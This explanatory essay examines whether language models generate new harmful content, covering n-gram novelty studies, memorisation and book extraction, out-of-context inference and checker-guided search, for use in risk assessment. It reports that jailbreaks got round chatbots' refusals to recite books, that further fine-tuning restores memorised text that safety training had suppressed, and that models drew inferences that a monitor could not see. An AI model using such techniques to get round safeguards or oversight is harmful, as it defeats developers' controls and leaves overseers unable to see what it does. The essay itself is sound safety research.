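# Whether language models generate new harmful content, and how risk assessments should treat it

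## What counts as new harmful content

A large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, learns from a very large body of text and writes text in reply to requests. Most requests are harmless, but some people ask for a false news story, abuse aimed at a particular person or instructions for a weapon, and models sometimes produce them. How much harm this adds depends partly on whether the output is new. One common view, often expressed in the phrase "stochastic parrot", is that harmful output cannot be new because a model has only the text it learned from, so it repeats or rearranges what anyone could already read. This view uses "new" in two claims, one about how models work and one about where harm comes from.

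### From training data to text

Developers build a model in stages. The first, pre-training, takes the most computing power. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, describe runs of weeks or months in which a model works through billions or trillions of examples, many of them from the internet. Software cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and the model has to predict each token from the ones before it. *Reinforcement Pre-Training* (2025) gives the goal as a sum that training should make as large as possible:

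log P(x₁ | x₀) + log P(x₂ | x₀, x₁) + log P(x₃ | x₀, x₁, x₂) + …

Here x₀, x₁, x₂, ... are the successive tokens of a training text, and P is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. Suppose a cookbook contains the words "Whisk the egg whites", and the model gives "whites" a probability of 0.6 after "Whisk the egg". That token adds log 0.6, about −0.51, to the sum. At a probability of 0.9, it would add about −0.11. The training program then adjusts the weights, which are the model's internal numbers, to make "whites" slightly more likely. After trillions of such corrections, the weights hold grammar, facts, writing styles and some whole passages.

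A language model generates text one token at a time. It computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, the software picks one, usually with some randomness, and the model predicts again from the lengthened text. This process doesn't look up documents, but nothing in it prevents the model from copying its training data. *Memorization and Generalization in Generative Models* (2026) points out that a model that perfectly reproduced its training set would, in a narrow sense, have solved the problem it was trained to solve. The training goal doesn't specify how the model should respond to a request unlike anything in the data.

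A model that has only been pre-trained makes a poor assistant. When asked a factual question, it often repeats the question or produces variations on it, as Millière (2025) notes in *Normative Conflicts and Shallow AI Alignment*. Developers therefore train it further on examples of requests with good answers, and then usually train it with rewards. With human feedback, people compare several of the model's answers to one request, a second model learns to predict their preferences, and the developers adjust the first model towards answers that the second one scores highly. Much of a chatbot's tendency to refuse dangerous requests comes from this reward stage.

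Another version needs no human judge. The model attempts a problem with a checkable answer, such as one in mathematics or programming, and a program compares the attempt with the known answer or tests the code. The reward depends only on the result. The model writes the rewarded text itself, so this stage no longer trains it to match human text. The term "training data" covers the pre-training text and the examples and rewards that come later.

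Many recent models also write out intermediate steps before they answer, and developers connect them to tools. A search tool gives the model current web pages, and a code tool runs a program the model has written and returns the result. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026), a test on unsolved mathematics problems, gave models a command line, a text editor, Python, a computer algebra system and an offline library of 476,000 mathematics papers. Whatever a tool returns can enter the answer, so a model may correctly report yesterday's news, or a number that nobody had calculated before, though neither was in its training data. This refutes the claim that models can only repeat what they learned, but only in its most literal form.

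### Four degrees of novelty

A model's output can be closer to its training data or further from it. A recipe for meringue, which is egg white whisked with sugar and baked, can illustrate four degrees of distance.

A *copy* is output that appears word for word, or nearly so, in the training data. For example, a user asks for a meringue recipe and the model prints the one from a well-known cookbook.

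A *recombination* is new text that the model assembles from facts or forms already in the data. For example, a model might take the egg whites and sugar from a basic meringue recipe, the cardamom from a recipe for Swedish buns and the layout from a cooking blog, and write a recipe for cardamom meringue that doesn't appear on any existing page.

An *inference* is a correct statement that no training document contains but that follows from several of them. For example, one page might explain that traces of fat stop egg whites from foaming, and another, about washing up, might mention that plastic bowls keep a film of grease. A model that warned against whisking meringue in a plastic bowl would have drawn an inference if no page had combined these facts.

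A *discovery* is a correct and useful result that no person had published before. In the mid-2010s, cooks found that the liquid from a tin of chickpeas whips into a foam much like egg white and bakes into meringue. If a model had proposed this in 2010, it would have been a discovery, though someone would have had to whisk the liquid to confirm that it worked.

Language models can easily recombine existing material into new wording. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10⁹⁴ different twenty-token passages, while a training set of ten trillion tokens contains at most about 10¹³. Nearly all the possible passages are gibberish, but the sensible ones still far outnumber those that anyone has written. New wording is therefore little evidence of new content. According to *LLM generation novelty through the lens of semantic similarity* (2025), most earlier research relied on measures of text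 overlap, which can be used to identify copies but not to distinguish recombinations from discoveries.

The upper degrees of novelty overlap. An inference is also a discovery if its conclusion is useful and nobody had published it, and discoveries often combine old ideas in new ways. In *Can computer models help us to understand human creativity?* (National Humanities Center, 2010), the philosopher Margaret Boden counts unfamiliar combinations of familiar ideas as one of three main kinds of creativity. One of her examples is the physicist's comparison of the atom to the solar system. She adds that the combined ideas need an intelligible link, unlike marbles shaken together in a bag.

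A model that only recombines known ideas may still make a discovery. In May 2026 OpenAI announced that one of its models had refuted the unit distance conjecture, which the mathematician Paul Erdős posed in 1946. According to Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI*, the model used ideas from a distant branch of mathematics that no one had successfully applied to this problem. The result was new, although the tools used to reach it were already published. Adamczewski and Bloom observe that solutions to open problems often synthesise existing techniques, and that experts can need time to tell a significant new idea from repackaged work.

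### New compared with what?

A child can have an idea that is new to them but has been in textbooks for years. Boden calls such an idea "psychologically creative" and reserves "historically creative" for an idea that, so far as anyone knows, nobody has had before. Paul and Stokes point out in *Attributing Creativity* that there are cases in between, since something can be new relative to one comparison class and old relative to another.

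Whether a language model's output is new depends on whether it is compared with the model's training data, the public internet, what the user knows, or human knowledge as a whole. Suppose a model whose training data ends in 2013 suggests chickpea meringue to a home baker in 2016. The idea is absent from the training data and new to the baker, but it is already widespread on the internet, so it adds nothing to human knowledge. Conversely, if a model repeats a page that its owner has since deleted, or a book that was never online, the output is a copy of training data but new to the public internet.

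One case shows how hard the last comparison is to make. Thomas Bloom's website lists more than a thousand of Erdős's problems and marks each as open or solved. On Christmas morning 2025, Kevin Barreto posted an AI-generated proof of problem 333 there. He believed it was the first problem on the list that a language model had solved on its own. Within hours, Quanta Magazine reports, another user pointed to a 1977 paper in which Erdős had settled the question himself, so the solution was new to Barreto and the website but not to mathematics.

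*Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini* (Feng, Trinh and colleagues, 2026) reports the same difficulty on a larger scale. The team ran an AI system on 700 problems that the website listed as open and ended with 13 correct answers to the intended questions. Eight of these problems already had published solutions. The system itself had identified the published solution in five of those cases. In the other three it seemed to have solved the problem independently, although the team could not rule out that it had learned the answer during pre-training, a risk they call "subconscious plagiarism". The remaining five of the 13 results looked new. The team had counted nine as new before it searched the literature properly, and the experts found this search harder than checking the proofs.

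One of the eight, problem 1089, was answered in an offhand remark in a 1981 paper whose authors seem not to have realised they had resolved it. The answer was public for more than forty years but effectively unavailable. Establishing whether a dangerous output is new requires the same kind of search, probably in a less tidy literature and without a curated list to start from.

For misuse, the most important question is often whether the content gives users a method they could not have found or followed alone. Such a method greatly helps a person who wants to do harm, and it matters little to them whether it is also new to science. A *known threat*, meaning a way of causing harm that someone has already documented, can therefore still be new to the user.

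### Novelty, correctness and harm

Whether output is new, whether it is correct or works, and whether it does harm are three separate questions. New output is often wrong. Of the 200 answers that Feng and colleagues could grade, they judged 137 fundamentally flawed. Another 50 were technically correct but relied on a reading of the problem that Erdős had not intended, leaving 13 that correctly solved the problem as intended. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Creativity* (2023) cites Immanuel Kant's remark that there can be "original nonsense". It also discusses creative accounting that cheats investors, which is new and effective but harmful.

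If a model invents a meringue recipe that calls for whisked egg yolks, the recipe is new and wrong, and the baker wastes an afternoon. If it invents a story that a named bakery's meringues poisoned a dozen children, the story is also new and wrong, but it harms the bakery because customers believe it and stay away. An insult about the baker's accent is harmful whether or not it is accurate.

Harmful instructions, like a recipe, usually have to be correct to be useful. Incorrect instructions can injure the person who follows them, as a wrong dose of medicine can, but they seldom help someone who wants to injure others. Millière reviews several harms, including hate speech, false or misleading information, and "information hazards", which arise from accurate information that people can use to cause harm. Dangerous instructions belong in the last category.

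| Type of harm | Does the harm require novelty? | Does the harm require correctness? |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions | No. A documented method can do harm once it reaches someone who lacked it. | Usually. A wrong method mostly fails. |
| Misinformation | No. An old rumour can do damage again, though a current event tends to need a fresh one. | No. People come to harm by believing something false. |
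| Abusive text | No. A stock insult still hurts, though details about the target can make it worse. | No. |

Content in any of the three rows can be harmful without being new. When novelty makes a rumour or an insult more harmful, recombining existing material is enough to provide it. The difference between recombination and discovery matters mainly for instructions, because a new method has to work.

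### The argument from public material

Written out, the view that models add nothing has two premises:

1. Language models only rearrange public material.
2. Rearranged public material adds no risk.
3. Therefore language models add no risk.

The conclusion follows if both premises are true and "rearrange" has the same meaning in each, but these conditions are hard to meet together. If rearranging loosely covers any use of published ideas, including the refutation of the unit distance conjecture, the first premise is easy to defend. The second premise then implies that research built on published work can never create a danger, which is hard to believe. If rearranging strictly means copying and recombining, the second premise is more plausible, but the unit distance result counts against the first.

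Someone who doubts that language models generate new harmful content could make the weaker claim that they rarely do. They could argue that success in mathematics, where a computer can often check the answer, may not carry over to fields where someone has to run an experiment, and that perhaps nearly all the harmful text people actually obtain from models is copied or recombined. On this view, models add little risk, though how much still has to be estimated.

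The second premise has influence outside academic debate. According to the law firm Mayer Brown (2025), California's SB 53, a 2025 law on large AI developers, excludes from its definition of "catastrophic risk" any risk from information that is "publicly accessible in a substantially similar form" from a source other than an AI model of this general kind. This wording compares the output with public sources, not with the training data or the user's abilities. How much the law excludes depends largely on how "substantially similar form" is interpreted. Ten scattered papers and one ordered list of steps may contain the same information, but a beginner could use only the list.

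Even pure retrieval can change what people can do. Scientific American reports that in the months after October 2025, AI tools helped get about 100 Erdős problems marked as solved, mostly through better literature search. Many of the solutions were already public, but the mathematicians who wanted them did not have them. A would-be attacker may not gain as much, because they may find what they need with an ordinary search engine, or may fail for lack of equipment and practical skill regardless of what the model writes.

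The *baseline* is what a person could achieve without the model, usually with ordinary internet access. *Uplift* is how much the model improves that person's performance over the baseline. Researchers measure it by comparing people who have the model with people who do not, which Bengio and colleagues call an uplift study. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) applies the same comparison to risk, estimating it first without language models and then with them. The difference is the *marginal risk*, the expected harm that a model adds to what would have happened anyway. Uplift can be high when novelty is low, and the reverse, since an old method explained clearly may help a beginner a lot, while a real discovery gives no uplift to a beginner who cannot carry it out.

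*Red teaming* means deliberately trying to get harmful output or behaviour from a system to find its weaknesses. A red team that obtains dangerous instructions has shown that the model will produce them, but it needs a baseline to show that having them helps anyone.

Finally, both premises are about facts and methods that a person could look up, which fits instructions but fits libel badly. Someone spreading a libel against a baker needs only a name, a shop and a story that people will believe, and the story was not public until the model wrote it.

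## Measuring how much models copy their training text

Researchers with access to a language model's training data can partly test the claim that such models only repeat their training text. They can search the data by computer for every phrase in the model's output. The result depends heavily on how long a matching phrase must be to count as copying.

### N-grams and n-gram novelty

An *n-gram* is a sequence of n consecutive words, or of n consecutive tokens in studies that count tokens. The *n-gram novelty* of a text is the share of its n-grams that appear nowhere in the training data:

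n-gram novelty = (n-grams in the output that are absent from the training data) ÷ (all n-grams in the output)

Suppose a model's entire training data is two sentences, "the cat sat on the rug" and "the dog slept on the mat", and the model writes "the cat sat on the mat". This output contains four 3-grams. "The cat sat", "cat sat on" and "sat on the" are in the first training sentence and "on the mat" is in the second, so 3-gram novelty is zero. Of the output's two 5-grams, "the cat sat on the" is in the first training sentence but "cat sat on the mat" is in neither, so 5-gram novelty is 50%. The whole six-word sentence is new, so 6-gram novelty is 100%.

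Longer sequences are more likely to be new, because any sequence that contains a new phrase is itself new. A novelty percentage therefore means little without the sequence length, n, and a comparison with human writing, since people reuse common phrases too.

### Two early studies with different answers

The first study of this kind was *How much do language models copy from their training data?* by McCoy, Smolensky and colleagues (2021). They applied their method, RAVEN, to four types of model. Three were trained on 103 million words of Wikipedia, and the fourth, OpenAI's GPT-2, on 7.7 billion words of web pages. Each model wrote continuations of about 1,000 words for 1,000 openings from documents outside its training data. The team compared these with the human text that originally followed each opening.

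In every model's output, most sequences of five or more words were new. Short sequences were less often new than in the human text. For the Wikipedia models, 2% to 3% of two-word sequences were new, compared with 6% in the human text, and 17% to 22% of three-word sequences were new, compared with 31%. Sequences longer than six words were more often new in the models' text than in the human text. But the models sometimes copied long passages, and GPT-2 reproduced some of more than 1,000 words in full. The team suspected that repetition in the training data caused this copying. One 100-word passage that all three Wikipedia models reproduced occurs 56 times in their training data, in near-identical articles about an annual boat race.

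Three years later, Merrill, Elazar and Smith (2024) repeated the exercise with much more data in *Evaluating n-Gram Novelty of Language Models Using Rusty-DAWG* and got nearly the opposite result. They studied eight Pythia models, with 70 million to 12 billion weights, trained on the Pile. They built an index called Rusty-DAWG to search the Pile's 334 billion tokens. For sequences of up to four tokens, the largest model's text was slightly more novel than human text. For example, 8% of its 2-grams did not appear in the Pile, compared with 5% for human text. For longer sequences, the model's text was less novel, with 93% of its 10-grams new compared with 98% for human text.

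Larger models also copied more than smaller ones. For each position in a text, the team measured the length of the longest sequence ending there that appeared in the training data. The average was 4.2 tokens for the smallest model, 4.7 for human text and 6.2 for the largest model. McCoy and colleagues had found no clear effect of model size.

Much of the disagreement over long sequences probably comes from the human text used for comparison. McCoy and colleagues took theirs from the same collection as the training data. When Merrill and colleagues did this with the Pile, they found that a quarter of the supposedly unseen documents shared a sequence of 50 tokens with the training data, and that 2.4% were in it word for word. This overlap, known as contamination, makes human writing look less original than it is. The model's output looked more novel than the contaminated text at every length.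 The team therefore switched to Reddit posts and scientific papers written after the Pile was assembled. The model's longer sequences looked less novel than this later text.

Merrill and colleagues suggest that the scale of the training data may explain the difference for short sequences, since the Pile is about thirty times the size of GPT-2's training data. How the software picked tokens may also matter. In the 2021 study, it chose only among the 40 most likely tokens at each step, while the main 2024 results had no such limit. When Merrill and colleagues restricted the choice, novelty fell below that of human text even for short sequences. When the software always took the most likely token, only 69% of 10-grams were new. A user or developer can therefore change the amount of copying with one setting.

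The two studies reached different conclusions about whether models copy more than people do, but both found that most sequences of ten words or tokens in model output are new. This is enough to refute the idea that models mainly reproduce their training text.

### Memorised passages

An average can hide a few very long copies, so researchers use a different test to look for them. A model has *memorised* a passage if its weights store the passage in some form. *Extracting* the passage means getting the model to write it out.

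In the usual test, a researcher takes 100 consecutive tokens from a document known to be in the training data, prompts the model with the first 50, and checks whether it continues with exactly the other 50. *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright* (Cooper, 2026) gives 50 tokens, or about 37 words, as the accepted minimum for a match. A shorter match may just be a common phrase.

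Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, replaced the yes-or-no result with a probability. The chance that a model continues with exactly the right 50 tokens is the product of the chances it gives to each one:

p = P(x₅₁ | x₁ … x₅₀) × P(x₅₂ | x₁ … x₅₁) × … × P(x₁₀₀ | x₁ … x₉₉)

Even if the model gave every correct token a probability of 90%, p would be only 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%. The team counted a passage as extracted if p was at least 0.1%, which requires an average of about 87% per token. Ordinary prose is rarely that predictable for 50 tokens in a row, so a model that reaches this level has almost certainly memorised the passage. For one quotation from *The Great Gatsby*, the 30-billion-weight version of Meta's Llama 1 had a p of 35%, so a user who repeatedly supplied the opening would get the exact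 continuation about once in every three attempts.

The team applied this test to 200 books and 14 models whose weights anyone can download. Most models had not memorised most of the books, in whole or in part. However, the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 had memorised the first Harry Potter novel and *1984* almost entirely. Given only the first few words of the Harry Potter novel, it reproduced nearly all the rest.

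Models copy a passage far more often when it is repeated in their training data, as the boat race articles suggested. *LLMs Can Leak Training Data But Do They Want To?* (2026) reports results for models whose training data is public. OLMo 3 reproduced the next 50 tokens of a training document in about 1.3% of attempts, and a model called Comma did so in about 2.2%. Comma's rate rose from 0.9% for passages that occurred once in its training data to 48.5% for those that occurred ten times or more, although only 26 of the 1,000 passages tested were that common.

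This supports part of the argument that copying adds little risk. A model is most likely to reproduce passages that appear many times in its training data, and these are usually easy to find elsewhere. It is much less likely to reproduce word for word a page from an obscure technical report, which may appear only once.

### Long passages from commercial models

Developers train commercial chatbots not to recite long copyrighted texts. In *Extracting books from production language models*, Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026) tested how well this worked on four chatbots in August and September 2025, measuring how much of a book each one reproduced in long, nearly exact passages. For the first Harry Potter novel, the highest shares were 95.8% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 76.8% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 70.3% for Grok 3 and 4.0% for GPT-4.1. Claude and GPT-4.1 produced the text only after a jailbreak, a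 prompt designed to get round a model's refusals. The team chose mostly books that Llama 3.1 was already known to have memorised, but most attempts on the eleven copyrighted books recovered 10% or less.

*Alignment Whack-a-Mole* (2026) made a more dramatic claim, which led to a dispute about measurement. Liu, Mireshghallah and colleagues trained GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3.1 further on novels, then asked them to write passages based on summaries of other books. They report that the models reproduced up to 85–90% of a book, counting every match of five or more words, pooled over 100 attempts at each passage.

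Cooper objects that a five-word match such as "two cups on the table" may occur by chance, and that a capable model could rebuild short phrases from the names and events the summaries supplied. He argues that the study should also have run the same procedure on books published after the models were trained, where any match would be a false positive. He also points out that GPT-4o still scored 19.4% on *The Handmaid's Tale* after further training on artificial stories, a result the study described as "near-zero extraction".

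A later version of the study adds two checks on chance matches and breaks the results down by length. When the further training used a different author, an average of 49% of a book counted as covered. About 77% of the covered words were in runs of five to nine words. Only 5.6% were in runs of 50 or more, which is roughly 3% of the text. Some books were far above that average, and in the children's novel *Coraline*, runs of 50 words or more covered 69% of the text. By the stricter standard, these results resemble the earlier ones, in that the models memorised a few famous books heavily and most books very little.

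More importantly for safety, the study also found that chatbot training suppressed memorised text without erasing it. Meta released two versions of the largest Llama 3.1 model, one from before chatbot training and one from after. The earlier version scored up to 92% on the five-word measure and recited as many as 2,680 words at a stretch, which cannot be chance. Chatbot training cut the score to between 10% and 25%, but further training on one novelist's books raised it to between 50% and 80%. The experiment covered only books, but if dangerous documents behave the same way, a model's refusal to recite one is no evidence that its weights don't contain it.

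Not every memorised passage is on the open web either. Liu, Mireshghallah and colleagues searched two large web collections for the longest passages they had recovered. About 90% of those over 150 words had no exact match, but that share fell to 13% when the researchers ignored capitals and punctuation. Of the 81 books, 80 appear in pirated libraries that feature in lawsuits over AI training, so the models may have learned from complete copies.

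### Copying in everyday answers

*Measuring Non-Adversarial Reproduction of Training Data in Large Language Models* (Aerni, Rando and colleagues, 2024) studied how models respond to ordinary requests, such as for a travel blog post or a tutorial. It counted text as reproduced if it belonged to a string of at least 50 characters, roughly eight to ten words, that also appeared online. By this measure, 7% to 15% of the models' text was reproduced, depending on the model. Long copies were rare, with about 2.5% of answers containing a reproduced string of 100 characters and about 0.01% containing one of 1,000.

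Explanatory text had three to ten times as much overlap as creative text, and encyclopedia-style entries had the most, at over 27%. The team also compared the models' explanations and short stories with human ones, and the typical human text had no such overlap. If the difference between explanatory and creative text extends to harmful requests, dangerous instructions should contain more copied wording than invented news stories or personal abuse.

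Some of the overlap was coincidence or common phrasing. To estimate how much, the team asked each model to write news articles about events from before and after its training data ended. Overlap was almost twice as high for the earlier events, so memorisation accounted for much of it.

### Tracing an answer back to its sources

The strongest check is to search all of a model's training data. *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool that does this for the OLMo models, whose training data the Allen Institute for AI has published in full. For one of these models, the data contains 3.2 billion documents and 4.6 trillion tokens, including the examples used in later training.

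The tool can look up phrases quickly because it uses an index of every position in the training data, sorted alphabetically by the text that follows. For each answer, it finds stretches of text that appear word for word in the data, each as long as possible, and keeps those that are longest or contain the rarest words. It then retrieves up to ten documents for each stretch and ranks them by how closely they match the topic of the conversation. The whole process takes about four and a half seconds. In one test, a model correctly solved a competition mathematics problem, and the tool found one line of its calculation, word for word, in the examples from later training.

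Such a match doesn't prove that the model took the line from that document. Liu, Blanton and colleagues warn against treating the documents as causes of the answer, or even as evidence for it. The tool can also miss a real source if the wording has changed. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) reports a test on code with renamed variables and functions. OLMoTrace did well on fragments of seven tokens, but beyond 15 tokens it fell far behind a rival method, because each new name broke the match. Renaming doesn't change what a program does, so the tool could fail to match malicious code that was just an old program with new names.

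Outsiders cannot run even this search on most commercial models, because the developers keep the training data secret. Researchers search substitute text instead. Aerni and colleagues, for example, used ten terabytes of web text collected up to March 2022. Their figures are a lower bound on copying, because the models were also trained on newer pages and private sources.

Another substitute is *membership inference*, guessing from a model's behaviour whether a particular text was in its training data. *The Surprising Effectiveness of Membership Inference with Simple N-Gram Coverage* (2025) describes a method in which a researcher gives the model the start of the text, collects several continuations and measures how much they overlap with the text's actual continuation. High overlap suggests that the model trained on the text.

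A model's ability to complete a passage exactly doesn't prove that the passage was in its training data. Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2025) showed this in *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On*. They trained models from scratch and collected 50-token passages whose second half the models could complete exactly. They then deleted every exact copy of these passages from the data and trained new models, which still completed about 40% of the deleted passages. A stricter filter, which also deleted partial matches, reduced this to about 1%. Some of the passages that the models still completed had near-copies in the data, and others followed a simple pattern, such as counting. A model trained after its developer has deleted every exact copy of a dangerous document may therefore still be able to recite parts of it.

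### What overlap cannot settle

Even a perfect search compares only words. Suppose the training data contains three sentences from cookery pages: "Traces of fat stop egg whites from foaming", "Drain the liquid from a tin of chickpeas" and "Whisk until it forms stiff peaks". One model writes "Egg white won't whip if there's any grease in it". All eight of its 3-grams are new, so its novelty is 100%, but it only restates the first sentence. Another model writes "Drain the liquid from a tin of chickpeas. Whisk until it forms stiff peaks." Ten of its twelve 3-grams are in the training data, so its novelty is only 17%, although it would have been a discovery before anyone had made meringue from chickpea liquid.

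Real writing shows the same mismatch. Saakyan, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Death of the Novel(ty)*, asked 26 professional writers to judge short expressions from *New Yorker* fiction and from stories by language models. An expression counted as creative if the writer found it original and it made sense both alone and in context. Across 8,618 judgements, expressions with higher n-gram novelty were somewhat more likely to be rated creative. But about 91% of the judgements on the most novel quarter of expressions did not rate them as creative. For example, GPT-5's description of a whisper that "embarrassed the chairs" was highly novel, but the writer who judged it thought it did not fit the passage. Conversely, about a quarter of the creative expressions had below-average novelty. One was "That's the bottom of the heart, where blood gathers", which is made of ordinary phrases.

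For the two OLMo models in the study, more novel expressions were less likely to fit their context, so a model's most original wording may be a sign of error. Human writing showed no such effect.

One remedy is to score quality alongside novelty. Padmakumar, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Memorization*, combine the two with a harmonic mean, which stays low unless both are high:

combined score = 2 × originality × quality ÷ (originality + quality)

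Here originality is the share of new n-grams, and quality is a rating from another language model, both on a scale from 0 to 1. Text with an originality of 0.9 and a quality of 0.1 scores 0.18. One task was to solve a practical problem with everyday objects, and the rating reflected whether the solution would work. On this task, an OLMo model with one billion weights and one with seven billion produced nearly the same share of new 5-grams, 51% and 52%. Quality rose from 0.28 to 0.46 with the larger model, still far below the 0.91 of the reference solutions. A measure of overlap alone would have missed nearly all of this improvement.

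The same study shows how much measured novelty depends on the collection searched. Of the 5-grams in the reference solutions, 75% were absent from the Pile, but only 60% were absent from Dolma, a collection several times larger. A dangerous method could likewise seem less novel when a researcher searches a larger collection, even though the method and its usefulness to an attacker haven't changed.

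## How models produce things absent from their training data

Overlap counts can show that a model's wording is new, but not how the model could produce a working method that no document contains. Known ways include combining existing parts, inferring a fact from scattered evidence, and making many attempts while a checker rejects the bad ones. Training on one narrow task can also change a model's behaviour in situations the task didn't cover.

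### Combining known parts

To produce a new combination, a model needs parts, which come from its training data or the prompt, and a pattern for fitting them together. Researchers find it hard to prove that a combination was absent from the training data, because modern models are trained on so much of the web that the data might contain almost any short program.

The language model talkie avoids this problem. Nick Levine, David Duvenaud and Alec Radford trained it on 260 billion tokens of English text from before 1931, according to Boing Boing's *Researchers built a language model that thinks it's still 1930* (2026). *Time Machine Experiments* (2026) notes that talkie's makers didn't use modern AI tools to transcribe the printed pages, because such tools can insert present-day facts.

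The makers then gave talkie problems in Python, a programming language that dates from 1991. *Introducing talkie* explains that the prompt included a few example Python functions and that the model had 100 attempts at each problem. In one case the prompt included a function that encodes a message by moving each letter five places along the alphabet, and talkie had to write the decoder. It wrote a correct one, which subtracts five where the encoder adds five. No text from before 1931 contains that program. Talkie had the encoder in the prompt to work from and, presumably, the much older idea that subtraction undoes addition.

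This is a modest success, since the main change was one sign. When a model gets 100 attempts per problem, someone also has to run them to find out which ones work. Next-token prediction doesn't test whether the parts of a combination work together, so new instructions, including dangerous ones, can fail. For example, one meringue recipe might call for two hours at 90°C and another for forty minutes at 150°C. If a model combines two hours with 150°C, the recipe is new but the meringue will burn, even though both numbers came from good recipes.

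### Inferring a fact from scattered evidence

If a developer deletes a dangerous fact from the training data, evidence for it may remain in other documents. *Connecting the Dots* (Treutlein, Choi and colleagues, 2024) was the first paper to show clearly that a model can put such evidence together.

"Connecting the Dots" (Treutlein et al., 2024) trained GPT-3.5 further on short exchanges about places with meaningless names, such as "City 50337". Each exchange gave only the distance or direction from that place to a real city at least 2,000 km away. City 50337 was Paris, but that fact appeared in none of the exchanges. A distance from Sydney puts the unknown place somewhere on a circle around Sydney. A distance from another city gives a second circle, which usually crosses the first at two points, and a distance from a third city shows which point is correct. A model that has learned where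 the real cities are can therefore identify the unknown one, but only by combining several exchanges.

The team trained ten models this way, each with five hidden cities and about 5,000 examples per city. The models then answered questions with none of the examples in the prompt. They correctly identified which city a name stood for 56% of the time on average. On multiple-choice questions about local food, they gave the correct dish a probability of 57%, even though the wrong options came from neighbouring countries. They wrote out no intermediate reasoning, so someone monitoring their output would have seen no sign of the inference.

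The team also put up to 200 of the documents in the prompt of GPT-3.5 without the extra training. This essentially failed, which suggests that the trained models had worked out the cities during training rather than when they were asked.

Results on other tasks were mixed. After seeing only inputs and outputs, models could often write down a simple function such as x + 14, but they struggled with more complicated functions and did poorly when the examples came from an unlabelled mixture of two functions. GPT-4 outperformed GPT-3.5 on all four tasks the team gave to both. The team thought 2024 models were unlikely to infer dangerous knowledge this way, because real evidence is messier and the inferences are harder.

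Later work found that models make inferences about themselves. Quanta Magazine's *The AI Was Fed Sloppy Code. It Turned Into Something Evil* (2025) describes an experiment in which the nonprofit Truthful AI trained models on choices such as preferring a 50% chance of $100 to a certain $50. The data contained no words like "risk", but a trained model described its approach as "bold" and "risk-seeking". *Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025) reports that models also use facts from earlier training to interpret examples they are given later.

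The same ability produces falsehoods. Huang, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Generalization or Hallucination?*, trained five models on statements about invented people. In one version, the data gave everyone's city but the language of only a fifth of them. If the Parisians in that fifth spoke French, the models gave French as the other Parisians' language too. In other versions the link was arbitrary, so that everyone from one country might write code in Java. The models often extended these arbitrary links to new people.

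To measure this, each model ranked ten possible answers from 0, the most probable, to 9. Random guessing would give the expected answer an average rank of 4.5. For real links between cities and languages, its average rank was between 0.00 and 0.13, depending on the model. For arbitrary links, the averages ranged from 0.15 to 4.55, so some models learned some coincidences almost as readily as real connections. Someone who gets an inferred fact from a model can't tell from the answer whether it rests on a cause or a coincidence, and would have to test it.

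### Searching with a checker

A system can also use testing to find an answer. A model generates many candidates, and a checker rejects those that fail. The checker can be a computer program, an experiment or a knowledgeable person. Often the model is also given the reason an attempt failed and tries again.

If each attempt has a probability p of being correct, and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of k attempts is correct is:

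1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

If each attempt independently has a 1% chance of being correct, the chance of at least one correct answer in 500 attempts is about 99.3%. The user would have about five correct answers and 495 wrong ones, but could not tell them apart without a checker. A perfect checker would pass only the five correct answers. If the checker also passed 1% of the wrong answers, about five of those would get through too, and about half of the answers that passed would be wrong.

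*Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* (2026) gives a theoretical reason to expect many failures. Discoveries are by definition missing from the training data, and the paper estimates how much is missing using the Good–Turing method, which counts the facts that occur only once. If 150 of 1,000 statements give a fact found nowhere else in the collection, about 15% of further statements from the same source should give new facts. But a model can only guess at the missing facts. The paper describes a small frontier of reasonable conjectures with far more falsehoods beyond it, and proves that even this frontier does not fully separate discoveries from hallucinations, which are plausible falsehoods.

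Mathematics suits this kind of search because a computer can check a proof. The mathematician Kevin Buzzard told Fortune (2026) that language models tend to fill gaps in an argument with plausible text. A single gap can ruin a long proof, and if each of 200 steps has a 99% chance of being right, the whole proof has only about a 13% chance of being right. Buzzard works on Lean, a computer language for writing proofs, in which a program checks each step and rejects any that doesn't follow from the ones before.

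In September 2025, people often still checked models' answers themselves. Willison (2025) quotes the computer scientist Scott Aaronson on using GPT-5 for a problem in quantum computing theory. The model made a wrong suggestion, Aaronson explained the mistake, and the answers improved over a few rounds. Aaronson thought at the time that AI almost certainly could not write a whole research paper that was correct and good.

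Fourteen months later, in November 2026, the startup Physical Superintelligence proved the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture with an AI research system that ran a non-public Anthropic model. The conjecture implies that, for most inputs, a quantum computer can't answer yes-or-no questions about random data with exponentially fewer reads of the data than an ordinary computer needs. As Aaronson recalls in *The Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture (2008-2019)*, many specialists had tried to prove it, and the leading mathematician Terence Tao had spent an hour or two on it. Two mathematicians announced a proof in 2019, but the problem stayed open. The AI system found its proof on the third day of a run, according to The Quantum Insider's *AI-Assisted Proof Settles Longstanding Question About Quantum Speedups* (November 2026). In *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved!* (November 2026), Aaronson reports that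 the proof checker Lean has certified the proof and that human experts have worked through and understood it.

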